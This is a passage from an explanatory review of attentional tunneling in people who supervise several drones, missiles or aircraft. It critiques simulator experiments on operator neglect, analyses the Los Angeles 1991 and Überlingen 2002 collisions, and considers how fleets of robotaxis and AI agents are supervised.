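When returning to A loses the operator 20 seconds, the single-break plan is the best of the three if a second's delay to A is between 1.5 and 2.4 times as harmful as a second's wait elsewhere. When returning loses only 5 seconds, that plan is never the best. An operator who loses a lot of time on each return may therefore be right to let small jobs pile up for a while, though this could look like tunneling until they leave A.

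In the example, every second of waiting is equally harmful, which is often untrue in practice. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a model in which many AI agents share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent with a pending question can continue any work that does not depend on the answer, so the wait need not delay its task until that work runs out. Similarly, a drone can keep searching while it waits for someone to identify an orange patch. Other waits become harmful suddenly. B might wait 79 seconds without harm and then enter an airport's approach path. In that case, the total wait matters much less than whether B gets help in time.

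The time an operator needs to understand a vehicle's situation again after returning to it is also hard to measure. Crandall and colleagues estimated a similar delay in 2005 from how long a neglected robot took to start improving once the operator turned back to it, a period when its performance can keep falling. They warned that this estimate might not always be accurate. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse activity when someone was working on a drone, but not when that person had understood its situation again. Researchers therefore often lack one of the numbers they need to decide whether an operator stayed too long with one vehicle.

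### What the usual measures can show

Neglect time can show that an operator left a vehicle alone, but a long neglect time can be a good sign. In the maze study, it rose sharply as robot teams grew. People tended to micromanage when they had only a few robots, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. When they had more, they left each one alone for longer and sent some deeper into the maze. The researchers also stopped counting neglect time when a robot reached its goal, even if nobody gave it anything else to do, so the measure left out the idle time that an operator fixated on another robot would add.

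Fault detection time runs from the start of a fault to the operator's response, so it measures a delay in dealing with a real problem. But it doesn't distinguish between failing to notice a fault and noticing it but deciding to finish something else first. It also depends on how visible the fault is, as the operators who switched from paper checklists to marked displays showed. And if nothing goes wrong with B, the operator can ignore it for ten minutes without affecting the measure. Begault and colleagues point out that experimenters can usually introduce an abnormal event only once in a block of trials, so they cannot simply add more.

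In the 2025 dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects*, Lewis varied how compelling and how difficult one task was while people did several at once, then measured their performance on the competing tasks and their response to a rare event. Difficulty had the stronger influence, and a task that was both difficult and compelling did the most harm on both measures. Lewis treats this as the most tunneling, but a difficult task may need more attention, so some of the neglect could have been sensible.

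Gaze share is the percentage of looking time that goes to each vehicle. A 60% share for vehicle A over ten minutes could come from 36 ten-second looks or one six-minute look. Kulomäki and colleagues separately measured how often people sampled each task and how long each look lasted, which is more informative than the total share. The longest gap between looks at vehicle B would be even more useful for detecting neglect. None of these measures shows what the person was thinking about or whether B needed a look.

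The measure closest to the definition of tunneling belongs to a group that Crandall and Cummings call attention allocation efficiency, or how well the operator divides time among the robots. The group includes waits caused by lost situation awareness and the time people take to choose the next robot. Its most ambitious measure is the percentage of time that the operator serves the "right" robot. To estimate it, the researchers modeled how robots behave with and without attention, used a simulation to find a nearly optimal way of choosing among them, and compared people's choices with it. People chose the right robot less often as the team grew.

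Unlike the other measures, this one includes a standard for what the operator should have done. How good that standard is depends on the model and the scoring rule. In the maze, a lost robot cancelled out one collected object. If each robot had been worth ten objects, an operator should have started bringing robots out earlier, and some choices that were counted as right would have been wrong. In a later report, Crandall and colleagues noted that there are infinitely many possible strategies, so they searched only a simplified set for the best one. They also thought the method might be used to advise operators, and tested this idea in a study published in 2011.

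A low score does not identify tunneling either, because an operator can choose the wrong robot for many reasons. In the later report, people with eight robots often sent too many into the maze near the end, then rushed to get them out in the last minute and lost some. They had misjudged how much they could do in the time, which can happen without fixating on any one robot. To find tunneling, a researcher would have to identify cases where the operator stayed with a robot after the model would have switched to another, and check that the operator had enough information to know to leave.

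## Experiments that measured neglect of the other vehicles

One way to detect when an operator stays too long with one problem is to create another elsewhere in the meantime. Moray and Rotenberg did this in the 1980s with four simulated systems of heated water and pipes. According to Wickens and colleagues, who reviewed the experiment in 2003, one system failed and another failed 75 seconds later. People took much longer to detect the second failure. Moray and Rotenberg concluded that people tend to deal with problems one at a time.

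In 1996 Kerstholt and colleagues added an option to temporarily stabilize a failing system, which gave people time to deal with another. Most people didn't use it, even though it was the better strategy, but a few used it as they should have. This design comes closer to the definitions of tunneling because people had a better choice available.

Neither experiment involved vehicles. Wickens and colleagues searched for studies of one person monitoring several copies of the same system and found only one such study, with tasks much simpler than flying a drone. By then, their laboratory at the University of Illinois had begun building its own drone simulator.

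### One drone and three jobs

Wickens and Dixon started with a single drone in 2002. Their 18 student pilots each flew three missions of 50 to 70 minutes. The drone kept a fixed height and speed, and the pilot steered it with a joystick to ten places in turn. At each place, the pilot answered a question about the camera image, such as where the tanks were in relation to a building. Along the way, the pilot searched the image for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges.

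Each gauge had a bar that drifted slowly up and down. A bar entering the red zone counted as a system failure, which cleared itself after about 30 seconds if the pilot did nothing. To deal with a failure, the pilot pressed a button, identified the gauge and typed in the drone's coordinates.

The hardest part of the mission was inspecting a target. The pilot set the drone to circle the target automatically in an oval, then zoomed in and kept the camera on it while working out compass directions. The researchers timed some failures to begin about five seconds after an inspection started. Others came at easier moments, such as ordinary flight.

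Each pilot flew one mission without help, one in which an audible alarm announced failures and a voice read out the instructions, and one in which an autopilot steered. In ordinary flight, pilots detected more failures with either form of help, and they detected them faster with the alarm. During inspections, neither form of help made a reliable difference. Wickens and Dixon therefore suggested that inspecting a target kept pilots from attending to anything else.

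### How good is the evidence for a lockout?

Hard moments don't appear to have kept pilots from noticing failures. Across the three kinds of mission combined, pilots detected more than 86% of failures whenever they occurred, and detection rates did not differ significantly between easy and hard moments.

But those rates can't rule out a short lockout either. Inspecting a bunker took about 15 seconds on average. A failure that began five seconds into an inspection of that length continued for 20 seconds after the inspection ended, so a pilot could ignore the gauges throughout the inspection and still catch the failure. Wickens and Dixon acknowledge that their data are therefore compatible with pilots abandoning the gauges altogether.

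The response times fit a short lockout better. Pilots took seven seconds longer to deal with failures that came during a bunker inspection than with those in ordinary flight, and ten seconds longer when they were inspecting one of the ten planned targets. That is roughly how long they would have needed to finish what they were doing. But response time was measured until the pilot finished typing the report, so slow typing or moving back and forth between the two jobs would have had the same effect. The researchers also recorded each missed failure as a 30-second response, so the averages combine slow responses with misses. They did not record eye movements, which might have shown which explanation was right.

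The effect looks larger on unaided missions, where detection fell from 85% in ordinary flight to 72% during bunker inspections. These percentages are based on few events, because each mission had only eight failures, spread over five kinds of moment. The failure linked to a bunker also occurred only if the pilot found that bunker, and unaided pilots missed more than half of them.

With so few events, the alarm could have helped a good deal during bunker inspections without producing a significant result. The evidence from the planned targets, where pilots detected the same proportion of failures with the alarm as without it, is more convincing.

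Wickens and Dixon also compared the time pilots took to do an inspection and a failure report together against the sum of the times for each job alone. The two were about equal, as they would be if pilots did one job at a time. With the alarm or the autopilot, doing both took five or six seconds longer than the sum, but these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers think the extra time came from switching back and forth. If so, pilots were not fixating on one job, because they were still attending to both.

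The study found the clearest neglect in the opposite case, when a failure distracted pilots from the camera image. Unaided pilots normally found about 50% of the bunkers, but only 17% when a failure occurred at about the time the bunker came into view. With the alarm, the failure made no significant difference. The researchers' explanation is that the alarm let pilots finish with the gauges five or six seconds sooner and look back at the image before the bunker had passed.

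Pilots reporting a failure had to look at the gauge and the keypad, and they didn't know that a bunker was about to appear. Missing the bunker hurt their performance, but it doesn't show that they spent too long on the failure. Finishing an inspection before turning to the gauges doesn't show that they spent too long on the inspection either, because a ten-second delay in a 30-second window usually did no harm. At most, Wickens and Dixon showed that a hard visual task can hold attention for several seconds. They used only one drone, so they could not show that such a task makes operators neglect another vehicle.

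### Adding another drone

In 2003 Wickens and colleagues divided 36 student pilots into three groups of 12, one for each condition of the earlier study. Every pilot flew one mission with a single drone and one with two. Each drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad, and pilots usually had to turn their heads to look from one drone's displays to the other's. The researchers offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the best two pilots in each set of six.

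The table shows the results with one drone and then with two.

| Measure | No help | Alarm and spoken instructions | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to detect a failure | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |
| Bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |

Several of these differences could easily be due to chance. The fall from 85% to 73% in failures detected without help was not significant, but the smaller fall with the autopilot was. Pilots also took significantly longer to detect failures with two drones, both without help and with the autopilot. For the unaided pilots, the researchers report p < 0.01 for this slowdown, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value just under 0.05.

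The drop in bunkers found was highly significant overall and about the same size in all three groups. There is no good evidence that the alarm made pilots worse at searching, so the 28% doesn't show that it drew their attention from the camera to the gauges. The alarm group had already found fewer bunkers with one drone, and both it and the unaided group lost 17 percentage points when the second drone was added. The overall difference between these two groups was not significant (p = 0.24).

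Pilots with the alarm detected significantly more failures than unaided pilots did, in less than half the time, and the second drone did not significantly slow them down.

The autopilot mainly helped pilots find bunkers. Part of the gain came from staying on course, since unaided pilots strayed and about three in ten bunkers never came into view. Of the bunkers that did appear, unaided pilots found 76% with one drone and 52% with two, while pilots with the autopilot found 92% and 79%. Pilots who didn't have to steer therefore searched about as well with two drones as unaided pilots did with one. The autopilot did not significantly improve the detection of failures.

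Pilots performed the main mission about as well with two drones as with one. They steered about as accurately and answered questions about planned targets about as quickly and correctly, but they did worse on the tasks involving the gauges and the bunkers. This looks like a sensible order of priorities under a heavier load, although pilots had been told to treat all the tasks as equally important.

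The apparent lockout seen in 2002 did not recur. Pilots with the alarm detected nearly every failure, even in the middle of an inspection, and difficult moments slowed them by no more than two or three seconds. Wickens and colleagues attribute the change to the chance of winning a $10 prize. They believe the 2002 pilots tunneled by choice and could have avoided it.

This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, because every pilot in the 2003 experiment could win a prize. The two experiments also used different pilots, and the later one measured detection separately from typing. There may never have been much of a lockout, and the earlier study may have had too few failures to show the alarm's effect.

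### When both drones needed attention

Even when pilots had two drones, most of these results provide little evidence about whether one drone distracted the pilot from the other. The researchers timed each failure according to what the pilot was doing with the same drone, so a failure on drone B coincided with an inspection by drone A only by chance.

Wickens and colleagues analyzed those coincidences separately, again comparing the time pilots took to finish both jobs with the sum of the times for each job alone. Overall, pilots took longer than the sum, especially without help. The researchers conclude that pilots lost time by switching between the drones and might have been quicker finishing one job first. With the alarm, pilots seemed to take less time than the sum when an inspection on one drone coincided with a failure on the other, but there were too few such cases for a statistical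 test.

Another analysis tested directly for a lockout, in which the pilot ignores drone B until an inspection on drone A is done. If the inspection takes 20 seconds, a job on B that arrives five seconds into it would wait 15 seconds, and one that arrives 15 seconds into it would wait only five. A lockout should therefore produce a strong negative correlation between arrival time and response time. The measured correlation was slightly positive, at 0.13, and the researchers concluded that working on one drone did not shut out the other.

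This is the most direct evidence in the study, but it depends on inspections all taking about the same time, and they may not have. Suppose B's job arrives halfway through a 20-second inspection and waits 10 seconds, while on another occasion it arrives halfway through a 200-second inspection and waits 100 seconds. The job that arrived later in the inspection waited longer, although the pilot ignored B completely both times. Mixing short and long jobs can therefore hide a total lockout. The researchers got similar results when they analyzed each pair of tasks separately, which reduces this concern, but jobs of the same kind can also vary in length.

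Including only jobs that overlapped causes a related problem, because a long job is more likely than a short one to overlap with another. This could make overlapping jobs look slower than average even if switching did not slow pilots down. It could also explain why pilots finished the job on A faster when B's job arrived soon after it began. The researchers took this to mean that pilots hurried when they saw more work coming. But B's job can arrive 100 seconds into an inspection only if that inspection lasts more than 100 seconds, so late arrivals will go with long inspections whether or not anyone hurries.

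Wickens and colleagues also noticed that unaided pilots and those with the autopilot took about three seconds longer to detect a failure when they had a second drone. They suggest that pilots were switching between the monitors about every three seconds, which would not be tunneling. As in 2002, however, they had no eye-movement data to check this.

Their pilots also never faced a problem that might occupy them for minutes. After noticing a failure, a pilot took only about 11 seconds to identify the faulty system and type in the drone's coordinates. While the pilot inspected a target, the drone circled safely by itself. The researchers gave only "a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one person could control two drones, and expected substantial problems when the automation was imperfect.

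### More drones and more work

*Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) compared three drones with five. Twenty-four cadets at the US Air Force Academy practiced until they could do every task perfectly, then completed an eight-minute trial with each number of drones. An earlier study with the same simulator had compared two drones with four and found no significant differences from the number of drones alone.

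The cadets had five tasks, in a fixed order of priority. They had to identify unknown aircraft, accept or reject new routes that the computer suggested, pick out enemy tanks in the drones' photographs, respond within ten seconds when a status light turned yellow, and count symbols on the map.

With five drones instead of three, the cadets took 11.9 seconds to identify an unknown aircraft, up from 8.5, and 7.7 seconds to judge a new route, up from 6.1. They responded correctly to 71% of the status-light events, down from 91%. All three differences were highly significant. The cadets also rated their workload higher and their situation awareness lower, but they still found 92% of the enemy tanks, the same as with three drones.

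The cadets slowed down by 40% on the highest-priority task, while their performance on the third most important stayed the same, so they weren't simply dropping the least important work. The measures also can't show whether the cadets neglected any particular drone, because the status light and the unknown aircraft did not belong to a drone and the researchers averaged the other results over the whole fleet.

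Nelson and colleagues note that nothing went wrong with any of the drones during a trial. They suspected that a fire or a missile hit would change performance and workload enough to limit each person to perhaps two or three drones, but the experiment did not test this.

### Neglect without fixation

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell used the four-drone experiment already described to look more closely at how individuals coped with too much work. Operators performed significantly worse in the sessions with more changes of plan. In those sessions, they destroyed seven targets that a message had told them to leave alone, compared with one in the easier sessions.

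Some operators in the harder sessions became overwhelmed. According to Cummings and Mitchell, they either concentrated on fewer drones and ignored the rest, or tried to keep all four going and missed most of their deadlines.

The paper traces the flight paths of one operator of each kind. The operator who narrowed their attention worked with only two drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a threat area. The other operator tried to manage all four drones and took nearly five minutes to notice that one had stopped following its plan and was circling a target. That operator missed six targets, sent a drone through a threat area and eventually ordered two drones home to reduce the load.

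The operator who ignored two drones did better than the one who tried to watch everything, although the first operator's pattern of attention looks more like tunneling. The second operator let five minutes of neglect go unnoticed. A long period of neglect is therefore poor evidence that something else had captured the operator's attention. Concentrating on part of the fleet is also not always a mistake, provided the operator chooses which part and for how long.

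Cummings and Mitchell conclude more generally that overloaded operators did better if they temporarily concentrated on fewer drones. They did not statistically compare the two strategies, and any comparison would have been small, with only 12 participants. The operator who did better may also have been more capable, or less overwhelmed to begin with.

In that experiment, questions about the state of the mission arrived in a chat window and competed with the drones for the operators' attention. The operators' answers served as a measure of situation awareness. Cummings had used this method earlier in a simulation of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile with a built-in chat program, described in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (2004). The operator received questions, apparently from a superior, about past, present and future events involving the missiles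 and their targets. Navy ships already communicated by chat, so this seemed a realistic and unobtrusive way to measure workload and awareness.

However, a question from a superior is hard to ignore, and an operator may answer it while a missile waits for a new target. The delay would be neglect, but the measuring method would have helped cause it. It would not show fixation on one vehicle, because a chat message takes attention away from all the missiles.

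### Where pilots look when asked to find a drone

Eye tracking could fill some gaps in the older experiments. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) tracked the eyes of five professional military helicopter pilots who averaged 2,265 flight hours. The pilots sat in a helicopter simulator but did not have to fly. They assigned jobs to drones on a touch-screen map, starting with one drone and gradually working up to seven. The researchers occasionally gave them a written instruction to look at a particular drone and measured how long their eyes took to reach it.

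The idea was that a pilot who has lost track of a drone will have to search for it instead of looking straight at it. The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. None of the differences was significant.

Shillig and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pilots can keep track of far fewer than the five to seven drones they had expected. They base this mainly on the increase in response times from two drones to three, which they argue would have been significant without a few very slow responses early on that they blame on too little training. This is weak evidence, particularly because response times fell again with four drones. Drones were also added as the session went on, so the effect of having more of them is mixed up with practice and fatigue.

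A observation more relevant to tunneling is that when pilots looked at the wrong drone first, it tended to be one they had dealt with recently. Perhaps a drone continues to draw some of an operator's attention after the work on it is finished. But the researchers noticed this pattern while reviewing the recordings and give no figures for it. All the drones were also working normally, and the longest median delay was under a second. The delay measures how quickly pilots can find a drone once told to look for it, whereas an operator who has tunneled may know exactly where another drone is and still not look at it for minutes.

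### What the experiments isolate

None of these drone and missile experiments isolates tunneling on one vehicle at the expense of another. The Air Force Academy study shows only that performance gets worse with more vehicles, as do most of the reliable losses in the two-drone study. The two-drone study's separate analysis of the two monitors neither establishes nor rules out a lockout. The 2025 study did not reliably show even that the number of vehicles affects performance. Cummings and Mitchell documented one long case of neglect, but it occurred while the operator was trying to attend to every drone. The 2002 study provides the best evidence of absorption, but its operators had no other vehicle to neglect.

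A better test could let the operator put a troubled vehicle on hold, as Kerstholt and colleagues did. Drone A would develop a fault that takes several minutes to diagnose, but the operator could put it into a safe holding pattern at any time. Drone B would then develop a problem that the operator could see and fix quickly. Because pausing work on A would do little harm, staying with it would be hard to justify. An eye tracker could show whether the operator had looked at B before deciding to stay with A. A comparison group with an equally long but less absorbing job on A would help separate tunneling from ordinary workload.

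## Collisions in air traffic control, and the fleets supervised today

The drone experiments were simulated, but air traffic control has had real disasters in which two aircraft collided while one controller was busy with a third. Investigators have timed the radio calls to the second.

An air traffic controller, like a fleet operator, supervises many moving vehicles that each need only an occasional short instruction, and has to decide which one to deal with next. The main difference is that each aircraft under a controller has its own crew, while a neglected drone has only its software. Pilots can look out of the window and question or refuse an instruction, and many airliners carry equipment that warns them of a collision.

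Controllers also have to watch for dangers that arise between aircraft, which fan-out formulas leave out. Those formulas give each vehicle its own neglect time, as if the vehicles could not affect one another. In both collisions below, each aircraft was working normally and doing what its crew had been told to do. The danger came from their positions relative to each other, so a controller who checked either aircraft alone could have found nothing wrong.

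### Los Angeles, 1991

On the evening of February 1, 1991, a USAir Boeing 737 landed at Los Angeles and ran into a small Skywest airliner waiting on the same runway. The official death toll was 34, including all 12 people on the Skywest aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991) reconstructs what happened in the control tower.

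It was dark, but visibility was good. The controller responsible for the runway had seven aircraft on her radio frequency at the time of the collision and described the traffic as light to moderate.

At 18:03:38 the Skywest crew called from a taxiway that joined the runway partway along and asked to take off from there. The controller later testified that she didn't hear them give their location. At 18:04:44 she told them to move onto the runway and wait, because another aircraft was going to cross further down. They acknowledged five seconds later, in the last transmission the tower recorded from them.

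Wings West 5006, the aircraft that was supposed to cross, had left the controller's frequency by mistake. She called it four times between 18:04:11 and 18:04:52, and during that time she did not answer the USAir crew's first call to the tower. After Wings West 5006 returned to the frequency, she cleared it to cross at 18:05:16 and mentioned that other traffic would hold in position. She therefore still knew that the Skywest aircraft was on the runway.

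The USAir crew called again at 18:05:29. At 18:05:53 the controller cleared them to land on the runway where the Skywest aircraft had been waiting for more than a minute.

Fifteen seconds later, another aircraft, Wings West 5072, reported that it was ready to take off. The controller didn't have its flight progress strip, the slip of paper that carries a flight's details. She questioned the crew and consulted her supervisor, and the strip turned up misfiled at another position in the tower. Wings West 5072 was the same type of aircraft as the Skywest one, and the investigators believe that she saw it taxiing, mistook it for the Skywest aircraft and concluded that the runway was clear. The collision happened at 18:07.

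The NTSB names two "compelling distractions" that led to the accident: the controller's concern over Wings West 5006 and the search for the missing strip. The times in its own report show that she had already given the landing clearance before the search, so the search is a poor explanation for it. At most, the search took up the last minute in which she could have corrected the mistake. She also missed a clue during that minute, when the crew of Wings West 5072 told her they were at the full-length end of the runway. That should have made her ask where the Skywest aircraft was.

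Wings West 5006 is a better candidate, and the investigators believe that the controller became preoccupied with it and forgot about the Skywest aircraft. But she finished clearing Wings West 5006 to cross 37 seconds before she cleared the USAir flight to land, and she made other radio calls in between. Preoccupation may have helped her forget the Skywest aircraft, but her attention had moved on by the time she made the fatal mistake, so the mistake was more a case of forgetting than of tunneling.

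### What could have caught the mistake

No alarm warned the controller that the runway was occupied. The tower had a radar that showed aircraft on the ground, but the display at her position was out of service. Such equipment had been unreliable at Los Angeles for years, and in 1987 local managers wrote to the regional office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that they had "a serious problem".

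A working display might not have prevented the collision. It would have shown the Skywest aircraft without drawing attention to it, and the NTSB points out that a controller who had forgotten the aircraft would have had no particular reason to look there. Software to sound an audible alert was still in development and behind schedule.

The paper strips could have served as a reminder. National standards required the ground controller, who directs taxiing aircraft, to mark each strip with the assigned runway. Los Angeles had dropped this step to reduce the ground controller's workload. The strips went straight to the runway controller, who had to work out and remember each aircraft's position herself.

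The pilots did not catch the mistake either. Skywest instructed its crews to switch on their strobe and landing lights only after they were cleared for takeoff. The red beacon on the tail was partly hidden from directly behind, where the Boeing came from. The Boeing's first officer, who survived, saw the other aircraft only as he lowered the nose onto the runway. His crew had already called on the tower's frequency when the controller told Skywest to wait on the runway, but he didn't recall hearing the instruction.

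The NTSB listed management failures first in its finding of probable cause. The tower's managers had not provided the required backups, and the FAA had not supervised those managers properly. The NTSB said these failures "created an environment" in which the controller lost track of the traffic. Inspectors had checked the tower in 1989 and 1990 without noticing that the backups were missing.

The report is less consistent about her workload. It describes the traffic as moderate, the workload as normal and the staffing as adequate, but it also calls her combined duties "abnormally burdensome". These descriptions can both be true if the number of aircraft was ordinary and the burden came from having to remember them all without help. An evaluation of her performance six weeks earlier had also found five deficiencies, and the investigators concluded that some of them recurred on the night of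 the accident.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. A control center in Zurich was responsible for both. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

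Two controllers were on duty that night, but one went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15 (all times are in UTC). Management knew about this long-standing arrangement and tolerated it. The remaining controller had one assistant, who was not qualified to direct aircraft.

Meanwhile, technicians were changing the center's computer systems. Their work removed the visual warning that normally appeared on the radar screen when two aircraft got too close. It also shut down the main telephone lines to neighboring centers, and the backup telephone system was faulty.

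A delayed Airbus then needed guidance to the nearby airport at Friedrichshafen. The controller had to roll his chair to a second workstation and handle it on a different frequency. He also tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen but couldn't get through.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:26:36 | The controller clears the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet. |
| 21:29:50 | The Boeing levels off. Its crew does not have to report this. |
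| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew makes contact and reports the same altitude. The aircraft are about 64 nautical miles apart, on crossing paths. |
| 21:33:24 | A warning appears at the neighboring center in Karlsruhe, where controllers begin trying to telephone Zurich. |
| 21:33:49 | This is the last moment at which an ordinary instruction to descend would keep the aircraft properly separated. |
| 21:34:42 | Equipment on both aircraft warns the crews of nearby traffic. |
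| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | The onboard equipment tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 21:35:00 | An audible alarm sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending. The controller does not hear the message. |
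| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

After the Tupolev's first call, the controller had more than three and a half minutes to prevent the conflict with a routine instruction. He gave that instruction, which took just under eight seconds to say, one minute too late.

While the controller worked on the Airbus, the second workstation's screen also showed the Tupolev and, from about 21:32:38, the Boeing. But the two screens used different scales, which could have distorted his judgment of distance. He may have looked at both aircraft without noticing the conflict.

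This period fits the definition of tunneling fairly well. As with the landing gear light in the Everglades crash, a minor fault (here, a dead telephone line) took up attention that a more serious problem needed. The BFU says the calls "bound his concentration" and that he neglected the other two aircraft for a time.

In the final 40 seconds, however, the controller returned to the Tupolev, saw that it had begun to descend, and considered the problem solved. He then went back to the Airbus, whose crew had just called again. He didn't know that the Boeing was also descending, and his screen could not have shown this until it refreshed at 21:35:24. If he made an attention error at this stage, it was turning away from the Tupolev and the Boeing too soon.

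### Which warnings failed, and how much they mattered

The missing visual warning probably mattered most. According to the BFU, it would have appeared on both of the controller's screens and given him time to separate the aircraft. A similar warning in Karlsruhe came 25 seconds before the deadline for a routine instruction. Controllers there telephoned Zurich 11 times but could not get through.

The audible alarm was still connected, and later checks found no malfunction, but nobody heard it. It sounded 11 seconds after the controller had first told the Tupolev to descend, so it could only have alerted him to a conflict he already knew about. The missed alarm is therefore weak evidence that tunneling caused the collision.

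Having a crew in each aircraft both helped and hurt. The onboard systems would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed their instructions. The Boeing's crew did, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller instead. The international rules on which to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory. The same problem can arise with a drone if its operator and collision-avoidance software give it conflicting commands.

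According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time and that the Tupolev's crew descended when its onboard equipment instructed it to climb. The BFU also lists systemic causes, including the poor integration of this equipment into aviation rules and management's failure to keep all open workstations staffed at night.

The report says that the controller set his priorities badly and did not think of asking his assistant to handle the calls to Friedrichshafen. But it also concludes that he was "not in a position to safely execute" all the work he had taken on. The center's manual required a controller to give unrestricted attention to guiding an aircraft on its approach, so one person could not follow that rule and also watch the rest of the airspace.

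News outlets drew different conclusions from the same report. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, as the most widely criticized party. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* said human error was the primary cause of the crash.

### Does "tunneling" blame the wrong person?

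One objection to the word "tunneling" is that it makes a failure of the whole organization sound like a flaw in the mind of the last person involved. At Überlingen, the controller had agreed to his colleague's break, but management had tolerated such breaks for years. Nobody had fully explained to him what the technicians' work would disable, and he did not know that two more staff members were there that night who could have helped him.

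Hindsight makes this worse, because anyone reading the table above knows to watch the Boeing and the Tupolev, but the controller had to discover that. One way to counter hindsight is to reconstruct events as the participants saw them. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, began by building a more detailed timeline from the perspective of the controller and both crews.

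After the Los Angeles collision, the NTSB rejected the idea that telling controllers to pay better attention would remedy poor attention. It called the expectation that controllers could work for any length of time without error "unwarranted" and argued that the people who design and run such systems must plan for occasional lapses.

Explaining how someone's attention failed is not the same as blaming them for it. Zurich had left one controller alone at night for years, so thin staffing alone does not explain why aircraft collided on this particular night. The explanation also has to include the Airbus, the telephone and the four minutes in which nobody spoke to the Tupolev. Those details also help in choosing a remedy. A second controller could have watched the upper airspace, and a visual warning could have interrupted the controller already on duty. At Los Angeles, more runway radar might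 have done little for a controller who had no reason to look at it.

The reply is stronger for Überlingen than for Los Angeles. The Überlingen controller needed only a few seconds to move the Tupolev, so doing his work in a different order would have prevented the conflict. That suggests his attention mattered and he was not simply overloaded. But he first had to notice the conflict, which required the steady monitoring that the second controller should have been there to do. At Los Angeles, "tunneling" describes at most an earlier stage of the events, and using it for the whole accident would hide the memory problem that the paper strips could have addressed.

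### Watching a fleet or answering its calls

Someone who supervises robotaxis or delivery drones today might watch the vehicles continuously, as an air traffic controller does, or answer requests for help as they arrive. A ratio of vehicles to operators would mean little without knowing which kind of work the operator does. Thirty vehicles are a lot to watch, but may be very few if each sends one short request a day. This comparison gives no current ratio or legal limit because there was no company, regulatory or legislative document from 2025 or 2026 to check one against.

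The collisions show that when one person does both and lets calls set the order of work, that person can miss a danger nobody has called about. The Airbus crew and the crew of Wings West 5072 got attention by calling the controller. The Skywest crew waited in silence for about two minutes, and the Tupolev's crew had no reason to call. The USAir crew called only about landing, which gave the controller no warning that another aircraft was on the runway.

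An assistant who only answers requests does not face that conflict, because the job allows them to ignore a vehicle that has not requested help. The risk is instead that the vehicle's software fails to detect a problem and request help. If a robotaxi misclassifies a closed road as open and sends no request, the assistant's attention makes no difference.

Tunneling can still happen once a request arrives. An assistant might spend ten minutes perfecting one car's route around a parked truck while other cars wait. The harm depends on how the company shares out the requests.

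Sharing requests limits the delay that one assistant's fixation can cause. Suppose ten assistants receive 100 requests at the same moment, and each request takes one minute to answer. If all the requests go into a shared pool, the last car waits nine minutes before an assistant reaches it. If one assistant spends the first ten minutes on a single car, the other nine handle the rest, and the last car waits ten minutes. But if each assistant is responsible for a fixed group of ten cars, the last car in the fixated assistant's group waits 18 minutes.

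The nine-minute wait in this example involves no tunneling. A power outage that shuts off a city's traffic lights could produce a surge like this if many robotaxis stop and request help at once. Stalled cars would then indicate overload, and telling the assistants to switch faster would not help much. To show fixation, an investigator would need records of an assistant staying with one car after its problem was solved, or while a more urgent request was visibly waiting.

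Requests do make that kind of investigation easier. The log records when each request arrived and when it was answered, so a company can see how long each car waited and what the assistant was doing meanwhile. Continuous monitoring leaves no such record unless someone tracks the operator's eyes. The log omits only the cars that should have sent a request but didn't.

People who run several AI coding agents at once are in a similar position, since an agent may stop to ask a question or may go wrong while appearing confident. The ParallelPilot figure described earlier is only the number of agents people felt comfortable supervising. No study from 2025 or 2026 was found that measured whether people absorbed in one agent neglected the others.

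## Alerts from the unwatched vehicles

When a vehicle alerts the operator to a fault, the operator doesn't have to remember to check it. But the alert can still go unanswered, as in Zurich, where the audible alarm worked and nobody heard it. Several things have to happen between a fault on drone B and a useful response from an operator who is busy with drone A, and tunneling can interfere with most of them.

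### From fault to response

The software first has to detect the fault. For example, it might compare the temperature of B's motor with a limit and raise an alert when the motor gets too hot. The operator's absorption in A does not affect this step.

The operator then has to notice the alert. Someone looking at A's camera picture can easily miss an amber symbol on B's panel. A sound reaches the operator wherever they are looking, but a hard visual task can keep them from noticing it too, an effect called inattentional deafness.

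Next, the operator has to work out which vehicle the alert is about. A plain beep could refer to any of them, so someone who has spent three minutes on A's problems may assume it signals another problem with A. If they realize it concerns another drone, they have to look away from A to find out which one. A voice alert that names the drone avoids the search, but it competes with any radio conversation.

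The operator also needs to know how urgent B's problem is. B might have ten seconds left or ten minutes, and the operator has to weigh that against what A needs. An absorbed operator will find this hard because they are focused on A and their knowledge of B is several minutes old. If every alert sounds the same, it is easiest for the operator to assume that this one can wait.

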